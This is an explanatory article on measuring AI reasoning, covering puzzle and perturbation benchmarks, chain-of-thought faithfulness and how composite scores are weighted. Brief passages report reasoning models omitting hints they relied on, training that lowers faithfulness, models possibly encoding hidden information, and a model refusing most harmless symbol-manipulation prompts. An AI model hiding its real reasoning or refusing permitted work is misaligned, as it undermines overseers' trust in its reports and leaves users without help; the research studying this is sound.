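*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, January 2026) tests planning with nearly all the search removed. It is based on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them. Ordinary Sokoban takes careful planning because a box pushed into a corner may be stuck there permanently. Monti and colleagues cite earlier work in which o1-preview, a 2024 reasoning model, solved only 10 to 12% of Sokoban puzzles by itself.

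SokoBench uses a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. In an eight-square corridor with the player at the left end, the solution is to move right six times. The corridors range in length from 5 to 100 in steps of 5, and each length appears in four orientations, making 80 maps. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b on every map eight times, with a cap of 32,768 tokens. An answer counted only if it matched the correct list of moves exactly.

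Accuracy declined once a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves and was close to zero in the longest corridors, mainly because the models miscounted the squares. On long corridors, the models also often repeated the same piece of reasoning until they reached the token cap. Monti and colleagues found that the amount of reasoning rose almost in proportion to the length of the corridor, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found that models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

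The researchers interpret the decline as a sign of a fundamental limit on planning ahead, but difficulty with counting or repetition is a simpler explanation and fits their evidence better. A corridor requires no decisions. The model only has to count a row of identical characters and write the same move the right number of times, so a failure is weak evidence about whether it could choose between moves. The researchers acknowledge that the corridors are mainly a sanity check and that results on them may not carry over to richer problems.

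Compounding errors do not fully explain the results here either, because GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose again at a length of about 50. Monti and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised something but could not confirm it.

### Writing code and calling a planner

A model that can run code can write a program with the rules of a puzzle and let the computer make every move, instead of carrying out a long plan by hand. This removes most slips in execution. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) demonstrates this with circuit problems, where each step depends on the one before. Leading models still failed on very long chains without tools, but their success rate per step stayed much more stable when they could use code.

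A planner also takes over the search, so the model only has to describe the starting state, the goal and, if they haven't been supplied, the rules. La Malfa and colleagues found that using a planner raised GPT-5.4's average on the four PlanBench tests from 28% to 97.5%, but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which was already solving nearly all the problems.

Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a planner and a correct set of rules for Sokoban, but its results improved only modestly. The model still had to describe each puzzle to the planner. In 320 runs, it made only seven errors that stopped the planner from reading the description. Far more often, it miscounted the squares and gave the planner a readable description of the wrong corridor.

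Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools because they wanted to measure reasoning. They compare this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could give the answers at once. The comparison is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, since a model may remember the standard program. It is weaker for an unfamiliar problem, where writing a correct description or a new program itself takes a good deal of reasoning.

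Speed, hardware and energy use also matter to someone who just needs a plan. Corrêa and colleagues point out that their planners ran on a single processor core and could solve some tasks in seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips and far more energy.

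## Whether a right answer shows that the model reasoned

A program can check that a plan reaches its goal without any record of how the model found the plan. Scoring for number series and syllogisms usually ignores the method too. In a well-known problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The question is how much she earns a day.

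The answer is $18, because 16 − 3 − 4 leaves 9 eggs, and 9 × 2 is 18. A model could work this out, or it could reproduce the answer from its training data. It could also start with the first number, subtract the middle ones and multiply by the last, a shortcut that works for many problems of this type. This also gives 18, but it doesn't require understanding what happens to the eggs.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) makes a similar division. It uses "memorization" for repeating stored text and "comprehension" for answering from learned associations. In one example, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the words alone are enough to pick the option "populated areas". The paper reserves "reasoning" for a search through intermediate steps, where the number of steps needed depends on the problem.

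### Process or outcome

Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Position*, argue that accuracy alone cannot show that a system reasoned, because reasoning is a process and an answer is only its product. They define reasoning as selecting and applying rules to prior beliefs and current evidence. A step is valid only if it comes from applying a rule exactly, not approximately or most of the time. They use the term "reasoning zombie" for a system that talks like a reasoner but lacks such a process.

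Burnell and colleagues normally don't count automatic pattern matching as reasoning, but they judge a system only by what it accomplishes. To prevent recall, they ask for private test items that no model has seen. They also ask for a variety of formats, because the quirks of one format can raise or lower a score.

Suppose a program does nothing but print "18". If the egg problem is the whole test, the program gets full marks, and someone who looks only at outcomes can't fault it. The program would fail a second problem with a different answer.

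The process view has trouble ruling out this program. Lawrence and Maasch accept that a program that answers "4" to every question meets their standard of exact rule application, though it is useless for arithmetic. Printing "18" must then be valid too. They also count a simple form of next-word prediction as valid, because it applies the formulas of probability exactly, even if the resulting text is false. Their definition therefore cannot separate recall from derivation until someone specifies which rules the solver should apply. For the egg problem, these would be the rules of arithmetic applied to the facts of the story. Lawrence and Maasch do ask researchers to spell out the definition for each problem setting.

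In practice, both views lead to much the same experiments. In their conference talk *What is AI reasoning?*, Lawrence and Maasch (2026) say they think that a perfect zombie, which would behave like a reasoner in all circumstances, exists only in theory, and that experiments can often expose an imperfect one. The two sides still differ over what to conclude when a model passes. Lawrence and Maasch quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." They accept that high scores are enough for some uses, but want guarantees about the process in areas such as medicine and policing, where an error in a rare, untested case could do serious harm.

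### Contamination and fresh items

Besides contamination with the test items themselves, Nwadike and colleagues describe task contamination, in which the training text contains other examples from the same benchmark. Someone who has seen three problems like Janet's may have to think about the fourth, but someone who has seen 10,000 will find the next one routine.

A program that generates new items for every test largely stops models from reproducing memorized answers, but it does not prevent task contamination, in which a model has been trained on examples of the same kind of task. For instance, a model tested on a logic grid puzzle with new names and clues may have been trained on thousands of other logic grid puzzles.

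Wrong answers can also help indicate whether a model reasoned. *MatheMagic*, which generates problems with altered rules of arithmetic, counts how often a model gives the answer that would be right under the ordinary rules. Such an answer suggests that the model relied on what it had learned, whereas any other wrong answer could be a slip. The less capable models kept giving the ordinary answers even after many examples of the new rules.

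### Changing the numbers or the wording

Researchers can also make new items by altering old ones. If Janet's ducks lay 24 eggs, and she eats five, bakes with seven and sells the rest for $3 each, the same steps give $36. A model that has memorized the original answer, $18, will get this wrong, but the shortcut of subtracting each number in turn and multiplying by the price still works. Adding an irrelevant number can catch the shortcut. If the original problem also mentions, before the price, that three of the ducks are brown, the shortcut gives (16 − 3 − 4 − 3) × 2 = 12 instead of 18.

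According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), studies from 2024 found that reordering the premises of GSM8K problems could lower accuracy by more than 30%, and adding a single clause could lower it by up to 65%. The 2026 paper applied seven kinds of alteration, at increasing strengths, to 100 of the problems. The stronger models it tested, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, largely coped with changes in format and wording. They did worst on questions with impossible premises, such as one in which Janet uses more eggs than her ducks lay. The right response is to point out the contradiction, but a model that always calculates will give a number.

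Changing how a problem's text appears affects some newer models much more than others. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrote problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways that changed only the text's appearance. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for two smaller open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mainly because it refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and a refusal is little evidence of whether a model could have solved the problem.

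Layout alone can lower a model's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text wound back and forth horizontally, but 65% when the same text ran vertically. The mathematics had not changed, so the model must have had difficulty reading the text. Typing errors may cause similar difficulty. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points in its thinking mode. The drop was smaller in its standard mode, although the two modes were about equally accurate on clean text.

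The clearest sign of possible recall in a recent leading model comes from a test on computer code. In CRUXEval, a public benchmark, the model reads a short program and predicts its output for a given input. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) kept 684 of the programs and gave each one ten new inputs. GPT-5.2 scored 99.12% on the original inputs and 19.52 points lower on the new ones, whereas Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher on the new ones. The new inputs may have been harder for GPT-5.2 for a reason other than recall, but Gemini 3 Pro's result shows that they were not harder for every model.

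### Changing the rules

A bigger change is to alter a rule that everyone takes for granted while keeping the type of problem the same. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with 11 tasks, including addition, programming, chess and drawing. They called the altered versions counterfactual. A model with a general method should do about as well on them, while one that had learned only the usual version should do worse.

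In base nine, for example, 7 + 5 is one nine plus three, written 13, so 27 + 15 is 43. A model that ignores the instruction to use base nine and adds in base ten will answer 42.

Wu and colleagues also asked the models an easier question to check whether they had understood the changed rule. For addition, they asked which number follows a given one; in base nine, 10 follows 8. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the usual ones, so misreading the instruction was probably not the main reason for the drop. Up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in addition but did not close it.

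On most altered tasks the models did better than chance, and models that were good at the usual version tended to be good at the altered one, so the results do not show that the models were merely reciting. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and recitation can coexist in varying proportions. They also found that all four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, and suggested that this was because bases 8 and 16 are more common in training text. That pattern did not fully hold in the later test by Cheng, Yang and colleagues, where GPT-4 did better in base 9 than in base 8.

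Altered rules can make a task harder even for a perfect reasoner. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. A musician who knows a tune in one key may recall it in that key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist, so some of the gap in performance between the usual and altered rules could reflect extra work.

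These models are now old, but smaller models still showed the effect in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025). When the rules contradicted ordinary facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

### Graded alterations in RE-IMAGINE

Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, arranged such alterations into three levels and automated them. Level 1 is the original problem. Level 2 changes its surface or values but keeps the steps needed to solve it. Level 3 adds a statement that revises something the problem said earlier. Applied to Janet's eggs, the main alterations could look like this:

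| Level | Alteration | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 16 eggs, 3 eaten, 4 baked, $2 each | $18 |
| 2 | New values | 24 eggs, 5 eaten, 7 baked, $3 each | $36 |
| 2 | Irrelevant information | Three of the ducks are brown | $18 |
| 3 | Value overwritten | Suppose she bakes with 6 eggs instead | $14 |
| 3 | New dependence | Suppose 3 eggs break before she sells the rest | $12 |
| 3 | New condition | Suppose she eats none if she bakes with more than 3 | $24 |

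The system starts with a short program that solves the original problem, alters the program, and runs it to get the new answer. GPT-4o then describes the change in words. As a check, GPT-4o also translates the new problem back into code, which must produce the same answer.

Most of the GPT, Llama and Phi models that Xu and colleagues tested solved about 95% of the original GSM8K problems. Changing only the values in the problems lowered accuracy by around 10% for nearly all of them. Adding irrelevant information lowered it less, especially for the larger models, and the level 3 changes lowered it most. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 3.3% of the problems with new values were faulty, so faulty problems could explain at most about a third of the drop caused by new values.

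The extra step that most level 3 changes add does not explain the results, because models did worse on level 3 problems with three steps than on original problems with seven. Unfamiliarity with the format probably explains some of the difference, because most models did significantly better on the altered problems when the examples in the prompt included both original and altered ones. A model that improves after seeing a few examples of a new format may already have been able to solve the problem.

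In one of the code tests, researchers added useless variables to programs and asked the models for a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. Models did worse when the useless variables had ordinary names than when their names contained the word "junk", so they had apparently used the names as a shortcut for deciding what to ignore.

### Scoring each step in DeduCE

A final answer does not show where a solution went wrong. Pandey, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *DeduCE*, therefore scored the intermediate conclusions. They give the model a problem with new numbers and the first k steps of a correct solution, and then check the value that it should reach l steps later. Across M problems, the score is

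consistency(k, l) = (problems with the right value at step k + l) / M

In the version with 24 eggs, the steps are 24 − 5 = 19, 19 − 7 = 12 and 12 × 3 = 36. With k = 1 and l = 2, the prompt includes the first result, that 19 eggs are left after breakfast, and the researchers look for 36 in the model's answer. Raising k tests whether the model can handle more premises, and raising l tests how many steps it can reason beyond them. A perfect reasoner would score 1 for every combination of k and l.

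Pandey and colleagues tested six models on 165 GSM8K problems with altered numbers. Adding premises made little difference, though the problems allowed seven at most. Consistency fell by 15 to 30% as the number of steps to be inferred rose from one to five. On the original problems, consistency was 1 at every length, which the researchers took as a sign of memorisation.

The perfect score on the original problems is weak evidence of memorisation, because the study included only problems whose original version every model had answered correctly. Models that got some of these right by luck or with difficulty would do worse on a new version even if they had memorised nothing.

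Accumulated errors may also explain the fall in accuracy over five steps. Qwen2.5-72B was right 91% of the time after one step. If each further step had the same independent chance of success, the model would be right about 64% of the time after five, a fall of 27 points. The researchers fitted a decline of 23 points. They also found frequent calculation errors, which carried through to later steps. In GPT-4o's classification of the mistakes, every model made more calculation errors than logic errors. So when accuracy drops after a change of numbers, the new calculations may simply be harder.

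Changing the numbers in a problem can also make its story absurd. Some of the altered problems had weeks of 97 days, and models misread them. This failure resembles the content effect in syllogisms and differs from remembering an old answer.

A second set of problems, which the researchers generated from scratch, provides better evidence that some skills were specific to GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra mathematical training, had a one-step score of 0.84 on the altered GSM8K problems, close to the general version's 0.89. On the generated problems it scored only 0.21, compared with 0.55 for the general version.

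### What the written steps can show

Reasoning models write out their steps, but correct steps don't show that the model used them to reach its answer. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish valid text, whose steps are correct and support the conclusion, from faithful text, which reflects the information that the model actually relied on. A model that remembered "18" could still write a correct derivation of it, which would be valid but not faithful.

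In some fields, a program can check whether reasoning is valid by redoing the arithmetic or replaying the moves. Elsewhere, researchers often ask another model to judge, which is less reliable. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gave reasoning models solutions that reached the right answer through invalid steps. When the models misjudged a solution, their internal activity tended to shift towards treating the reasoning as valid because the answer was right.

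One test of faithfulness is to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted mathematical errors in written reasoning and had models continue from there. Accuracy fell by 18% on average, by 56% for the small model Gemma 3 4B, and by 7% for GPT-5.2. A large drop shows that the answer depended on the text, but a small drop is ambiguous. The model may have corrected the error, or it may have ignored the text, which would make the text unfaithful.

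Another test puts a hint to the answer in the prompt. If the hint changes the model's answer, a full account of the reasoning should mention it. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used in only 1 to 20% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured faithfulness in 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted them better than model size did.

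*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three reasons why a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer: the model may justify an answer after settling on it, the text may support the computation without describing it, or the model may encode information in a form that readers cannot see. In an experiment reported in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, rewarding only correct answers during training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. This makes sense, because such a reward does not depend on whether the text describes the model's method accurately.

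A model's written steps may still contribute to its answer even if they don't mention a hint that influenced it. Nwadike and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava (2025), who object that many tests expect a model to mention everything that influenced it. A hint can affect the written steps, and through them the answer, without appearing in the text. There is also a theoretical reason to think that the text often contributes to the answer. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so it cannot carry out an arbitrarily long calculation before it starts to write. Writing down intermediate results lets it continue from them. This argument applies to long problems but has little bearing on the problem about Janet's eggs, which a model may well solve before writing anything.

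According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, no leading developer had published a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests as of November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both report some results but measure faithfulness differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

### People also rely on what is familiar

People would have trouble with some of these tests too. Most adults can add easily in base ten but would be slow and make mistakes in base nine, and we wouldn't conclude from this that they can't add. Burnell and colleagues note that a task's format can affect people's scores as well as those of AI systems, and people also show content effects in syllogisms.

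*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that language models solve problems as people sometimes do, with rules of thumb they have learned to use without grasping the principles behind them. The paper counts this as a form of reasoning, but accepts that reasoning without understanding is brittle and prone to errors of common sense.

Wu and colleagues suggest that people and models still differ. They expect people to do worse on unfamiliar versions of a task when time is short, but to manage them given enough time to think and revise. Testing this hypothesis would mean giving people and models the same altered problems under comparable conditions.

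Sensitivity to wording or familiar content therefore does not rule out reasoning. A drop in accuracy in base nine is weak evidence of recall, because almost everyone finds the task harder in that base. It would be much stronger evidence if a model could solve the egg problem with 16 eggs but not with 17, since the steps are the same and the arithmetic is no harder.

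## Combining the parts into one weighted score

A model tested on deduction, induction and planning has three scores. To turn them into one, researchers usually multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is the model's score on component i and wᵢ is that component's weight. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1, R also runs from 0 to 1.

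A higher number must mean better reasoning on every score that goes into the total. A card-sorting test counts errors, for example, so a researcher has to reverse the count before adding it to a percentage of right answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes three benchmarks of when models refuse requests, in which one raw score ran in the opposite direction from the other two. The average correlation between the three was −0.18, and adding them up cancelled part of what they had in common.

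### The weights and pass marks of Hendrycks and colleagues

Hendrycks and colleagues give on-the-spot reasoning 10 of the 100 points in their AGI score and divide those 10 points among five components. FANToM and ToMBench, in the table below, are benchmarks of theory of mind.

| Component | Points | Pass mark | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 86% on LogiQA 2.0 | 0 | 2 |
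| Induction | 4 | Raven's matrices, in words and in pictures; for each, 1 point from the 50th human percentile and 2 from the 90th | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 90% on Natural Plan and on PlanBench's Blocksworld | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors in the Wisconsin Card Sorting test | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | 0 | 7 |

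A model earns the points for deduction and adaptation by reaching the mark, provided that it has not memorised the items and can cope with small changes to them. For theory of mind and planning, the mark is only a minimum, and a model that reaches it could still lose the points on other evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues define each component by describing a task and expect people to grade models with the best tests available at the time, so two careful graders could arrive at different totals.

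GPT-5 could have earned its 2 points for induction either by beating 90% of people on one version of the matrices and fewer than half on the other, or by doing moderately well on both.

GPT-4's zero means that it missed every mark, not that it can't reason. With SolverLearner, a version of GPT-4 could infer simpler rules from examples.

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of the ten abilities 10% of the total score, partly to reward breadth and partly to reflect their "agnosticism" about which abilities matter most. Tests of fluid reasoning predict people's scores on other cognitive tests well, but they did not give reasoning extra weight because this correlation may not hold for AI systems. Within reasoning, they give induction 4 points, deduction 2 and planning 1. They split induction's points equally between its two formats to avoid favouring words or pictures. They do not explain in their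 appendix why planning is worth half as much as deduction.

They also describe their weights as one of many possible configurations, and warn that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero for storing long-term memories, a condition they compare to amnesia. They recommend reporting the scores for all ten abilities alongside the total.

### How the weights can decide the ranking

Suppose two models have the following scores:

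| | Induction | Deduction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Hendrycks and colleagues weight these three components 4:2:1. With those weights, A scores (4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3) / 7 = 0.73 and B scores 0.67. With equal weights, A drops to 0.60 and B rises to 0.73. A third option is the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores' product. Low scores reduce it more than they reduce the equal-weight average, and it gives 0.55 for A and 0.72 for B.

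| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 4:2:1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.55 | 0.72 |

Neither model has changed, and nobody has made an arithmetical mistake. To see when the order flips, subtract B's total from A's:

R(A) − R(B) = 0.3·w(induction) − 0.1·w(deduction) − 0.6·w(planning)

If induction keeps a weight of 4 and deduction a weight of 2, models A and B tie when planning has a weight of about 1.67. Giving planning the same weight as deduction would therefore put B first. A leads in exactly a quarter of all possible ways to divide the weight among the three components.

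Some rankings don't depend on the choice of weights. If A had beaten B on all three components, A would have ranked higher under any set of positive weights. A researcher who publishes a ranking can check how many pairs of models have one model ahead on every component, and which of the other pairs would swap places under other reasonable weights.

### When strength in one part hides failure in another

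Model A plans badly but ranks first under the 4:2:1 weights because its induction score makes up for its planning score. This property of a weighted sum is called compensation, and whether it is acceptable depends on the use. Poor planning may not matter to someone who needs a model to spot patterns in data, but it would matter a great deal to someone who needs one to run a warehouse, even if the model scored well on number series.

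Safety tests have the same problem. HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into one score, which people commonly read as a measure of how safe a model is. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that two models with the same score can differ sharply on a specific behaviour, so ranking models by score cannot show which is safer in that respect.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes compensation the main criticism of the score by Hendrycks and colleagues. Fourati argues that a system needs at least adequate ability in every area to count as general, because a weak part can hold back the whole. The proposed remedy uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

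M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest single score. Fourati takes the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's total from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. (The 58% comes from an earlier version of the scores; the current total is 57%.)

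Fourati also recalculates the score for reasoning alone. GPT-5's score falls from 7 points out of 10 to 19% with a weighted geometric mean and 5.5% with an unweighted one. Most of this fall comes from how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for adaptation, which would make either geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth. Using one hundredth instead would give 48% with weights and 35% without. There is no obvious reason to prefer either replacement.

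The zero also comes from a pass mark. A model gets full marks for adaptation if it makes 14 errors in the card-sorting test but nothing if it makes 15. One fewer error at that threshold would raise GPT-5 from 7 points to 8 on the ordinary sum, and from 19% to 76% on Fourati's weighted geometric mean. These component scores don't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, as they need to when the average penalizes low scores.

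Fourati also notes, as outside evidence, that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. This is weak support because percentages on different tests don't share a common scale. If the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had kept more of the easy puzzles, the match would have disappeared.

The underlying criticism still holds despite these objections. Hendrycks and colleagues make much the same point when they compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components. Fourati's figures show how much the total depends on assuming that strengths can make up for weaknesses, but they do not establish that 24% is closer to the truth.

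### Pass marks turn small differences into jumps

If a grader relies only on the pass marks in the table, two nearly identical models can get very different totals. For example, one model could score 85% on LogiQA 2.0, reach the 89th percentile on both versions of Raven's matrices, narrowly miss the marks for theory of mind and planning, and make 15 errors in card sorting. It would earn 1 point for each version of the matrices and nothing else, for a total of 2 out of 10. A second model that did very slightly better on each test, just enough to reach every mark, would score 10.

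Chance also matters more when a model's accuracy is near a mark. On a random sample of 500 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 85% would score at least 86% more than a quarter of the time. It could therefore get 2 points for deduction on one run of the test and none on the next.

Large differences can vanish in the same way. A model at the 50th percentile on the matrices and one at the 89th both earn 1 point, although the second scored higher than many more people.

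Pass marks limit how far a very high score on one task can make up for a low score on another. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system matches a well-educated adult, and they set several of their pass marks at the level people reach. A model that scores 99% on LogiQA 2.0 gets no more points than one that scores 86%, so superhuman deduction cannot make up for poor planning. The drawback is that the score jumps when a model reaches the mark. A gentler rule would give partial credit below the mark and no extra credit above it. A model at 85% would then get almost all of the points for deduction.

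### A large weight can have a small effect

Suppose a researcher tests a group of models and uses the 4:2:1 weights. All the models are good at induction and deduction, and their scores on each have a standard deviation of only 0.02. Their planning scores vary much more, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the three sets of scores are uncorrelated, each component's contribution to the variance of the total is proportional to the square of its weight times its standard deviation:

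| Component | Weight | Standard deviation | (Weight × standard deviation)² | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 4 | 0.02 | 0.0064 | 7% |
| Deduction | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0016 | 2% |
| Planning | 1 | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 92% |

Planning has one seventh of the weight but accounts for 92% of the differences in the total. The ranking would therefore depend almost entirely on planning, though the published weights would suggest that it depended mostly on induction. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that equal weights do not guarantee equal influence, because components differ in how much their scores vary and in how they vary together.

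When models reach the top of a test, as many have with block puzzles and syllogisms, the test still counts towards the total but no longer separates them. The ranking then depends on the tests where their scores still differ. A test that every model fails has the same effect. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, which makes up a tenth of the AGI score, so it contributed nothing to the 30-point gap between them.

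A researcher can give the components equal influence by standardising the scores, which means subtracting the group's average on each test and dividing by the standard deviation. But a model's score then depends on which other models are in the group, and can fall when a better one joins. In the example above, standardising would also make a difference of 0.02 in deduction, which could easily be due to chance, count as much as a difference of 0.30 in planning.

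### Where the weights could come from

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting amounts to a strong claim that all abilities matter equally. Reynolds proposes to start from factor analyses of people's test scores and give more weight to abilities more closely tied to general intelligence, then adjust for abilities that other abilities depend on. The illustrative weights include 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, and 6% for speed. Reynolds asks researchers to publish the equal-weight score next to the new one, and to show how the result varies with the mix of the two kinds of evidence.

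Applying these weights to the published component scores gives GPT-5 about 64% and GPT-4 about 30%, compared with 57% and 27% under equal weights. The increase is surprising because one of Reynolds's main complaints is that equal weights give too high a score to a system that cannot retain anything it learns. These weights reduce long-term memory storage from 10% of the total to 7%, so that failure lowers GPT-5's score even less.

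Human data may also be the wrong source, for the reason Hendrycks and colleagues give. Reynolds acknowledges this limitation and would replace the weights as evidence about AI systems accumulates, for example from experiments that impair one ability and measure the effect on the others.

Weights can be easier to justify when the combined score is meant to predict a specific outcome. A company that wants a model to diagnose faults in machinery could test a range of models on both reasoning puzzles and real faults, then choose the weights that make the puzzle score best predict performance on the faults. Those weights would be right for that purpose, but a company with a different purpose would need different ones. Without such a target, the data provide no basis for deciding whether induction should count four times as much as planning.

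Even a well-chosen weight is tied to a particular test. A 4:1 ratio means that going from 0 to 1 on the induction test is worth four times as much as going from 0 to 1 on the planning test. If the researcher replaces planning puzzles of at most five blocks with puzzles of several hundred, going from 0 to 1 on planning becomes a much greater achievement, and the old ratio undervalues it. Reynolds therefore describes weights as preferences over a range of scores, not as measures of a subject's general importance.

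### A score that defines reasoning or one that reflects it

Psychologists distinguish two ways a set of scores can relate to a construct. In a reflective model, the construct causes the scores, as a room's temperature determines the readings of all the thermometers in it. In a formative model, the scores make up the construct. A decathlon total, for example, is the sum of an athlete's points in ten events, and calculating it doesn't require assuming that an underlying decathlon ability causes the results.

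For a reflective model, the equation for each test is

sᵢ = λᵢθ + εᵢ

where θ is the ability, λᵢ is how strongly test i depends on it, and εᵢ is error that belongs to the test. In a formative model, the arrow runs the other way:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ + ζ

where ζ stands for whatever parts of the construct the tests leave out. If the designer simply defines the construct as the weighted sum, ζ is zero.

*A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) advises researchers to decide between the two before they analyse their data, by asking which way the causation runs and whether the indicators are interchangeable. Thermometers are interchangeable, so if two of them disagree, at least one is probably faulty. Removing the pole vault from the decathlon would change what the decathlon is, because the 1,500 metres cannot replace it. If an athlete is good at one and poor at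 the other, that does not indicate a measurement error.

Reflective and formative scores support different conclusions. If a reasoning score is reflective, a high score is evidence about θ, and therefore about how the model would do on reasoning tests it has never taken. Researchers can also estimate the λs from data instead of choosing weights by judgement, and they can replace a saturated test with a new one without changing what the score means. If the score is formative, it summarizes how a model did on a chosen list of tasks, according to a chosen rule. That can still be useful, but a high score gives no reason to expect good performance on a task that is not on the list.

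The score by Hendrycks and colleagues has features of both reflective and formative measures. They took their list of abilities from CHC theory, which treats people's test scores as reflections of underlying abilities. But they chose the weights themselves and define AGI as a score of 100%, which makes the total formative. They also say they do not treat the reasoning tests as a strong proxy for a system's overall intelligence. The calculation therefore does not support treating GPT-5's 7 out of 10 as a measurement of an underlying reasoning ability.

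According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological testing methods to language models, AI benchmarks often define their constructs only implicitly, through the tasks they happen to include. Researchers can test a reflective interpretation by checking whether one underlying dimension accounts for the answers. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* did this for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that models ought to refuse, and found that one dimension was not enough. Testing whether one dimension accounts for the components of reasoning would require examining how models' scores on them vary together.

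A formative score can also be useful for a purpose it wasn't designed for. If a weighted sum predicts how well new models diagnose faults, a company can rely on it for that purpose even if the sum doesn't reflect any single ability. But the company needs evidence that the score predicts this for models that weren't used to choose the weights.

### Profiles, minimum scores, percentiles and item-response models

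The simplest alternative is to publish the component scores without combining them. This set of scores, called a profile, would show that model A plans badly and that model B performs more evenly across the tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose profiles of ten faculties with no overall score.

A profile often fails to rank systems. Someone who has to choose between two systems will still weigh induction against planning, but privately, so nobody else can examine the weights. Profiles also still require combining scores. To give a system one score for reasoning, Burnell and colleagues have to combine its results on tests of deduction, induction and the other kinds of reasoning, which also requires weights.

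A profile can also hide changes within a component. Reynolds cites data from Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant text to the questions in several benchmarks. Across 32 comparisons, scores on individual questions typically changed by nearly seven percentage points, but gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so a model's average score typically changed by less than one point. A model whose deduction score stays at 0.7 may therefore be getting different questions right.

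Minimum scores prevent a strong result on one component from making up for a weak result on another. A buyer might require at least 0.5 on every component, which rules out model A whatever its induction score. Reynolds gives the example of a law firm that tests an AI research assistant and treats any citation to a case that cannot be found as a failure that good work elsewhere cannot offset. Minimum scores suit decisions in which a single weakness would be unacceptable, but they have the same sharp jumps as pass marks. Fourati notes that when models are ranked by their lowest score, progress on any other part leaves the result unchanged.

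Human percentiles give different tests a common unit. A score of 0.7 on syllogisms and a score of 0.7 on block puzzles may represent very different achievements, but beating 70% of people means the same thing on both. Burnell and colleagues would compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, giving both the same instructions, answer format and tools. Testing people this way is expensive, and researchers would have to repeat it for every new test.

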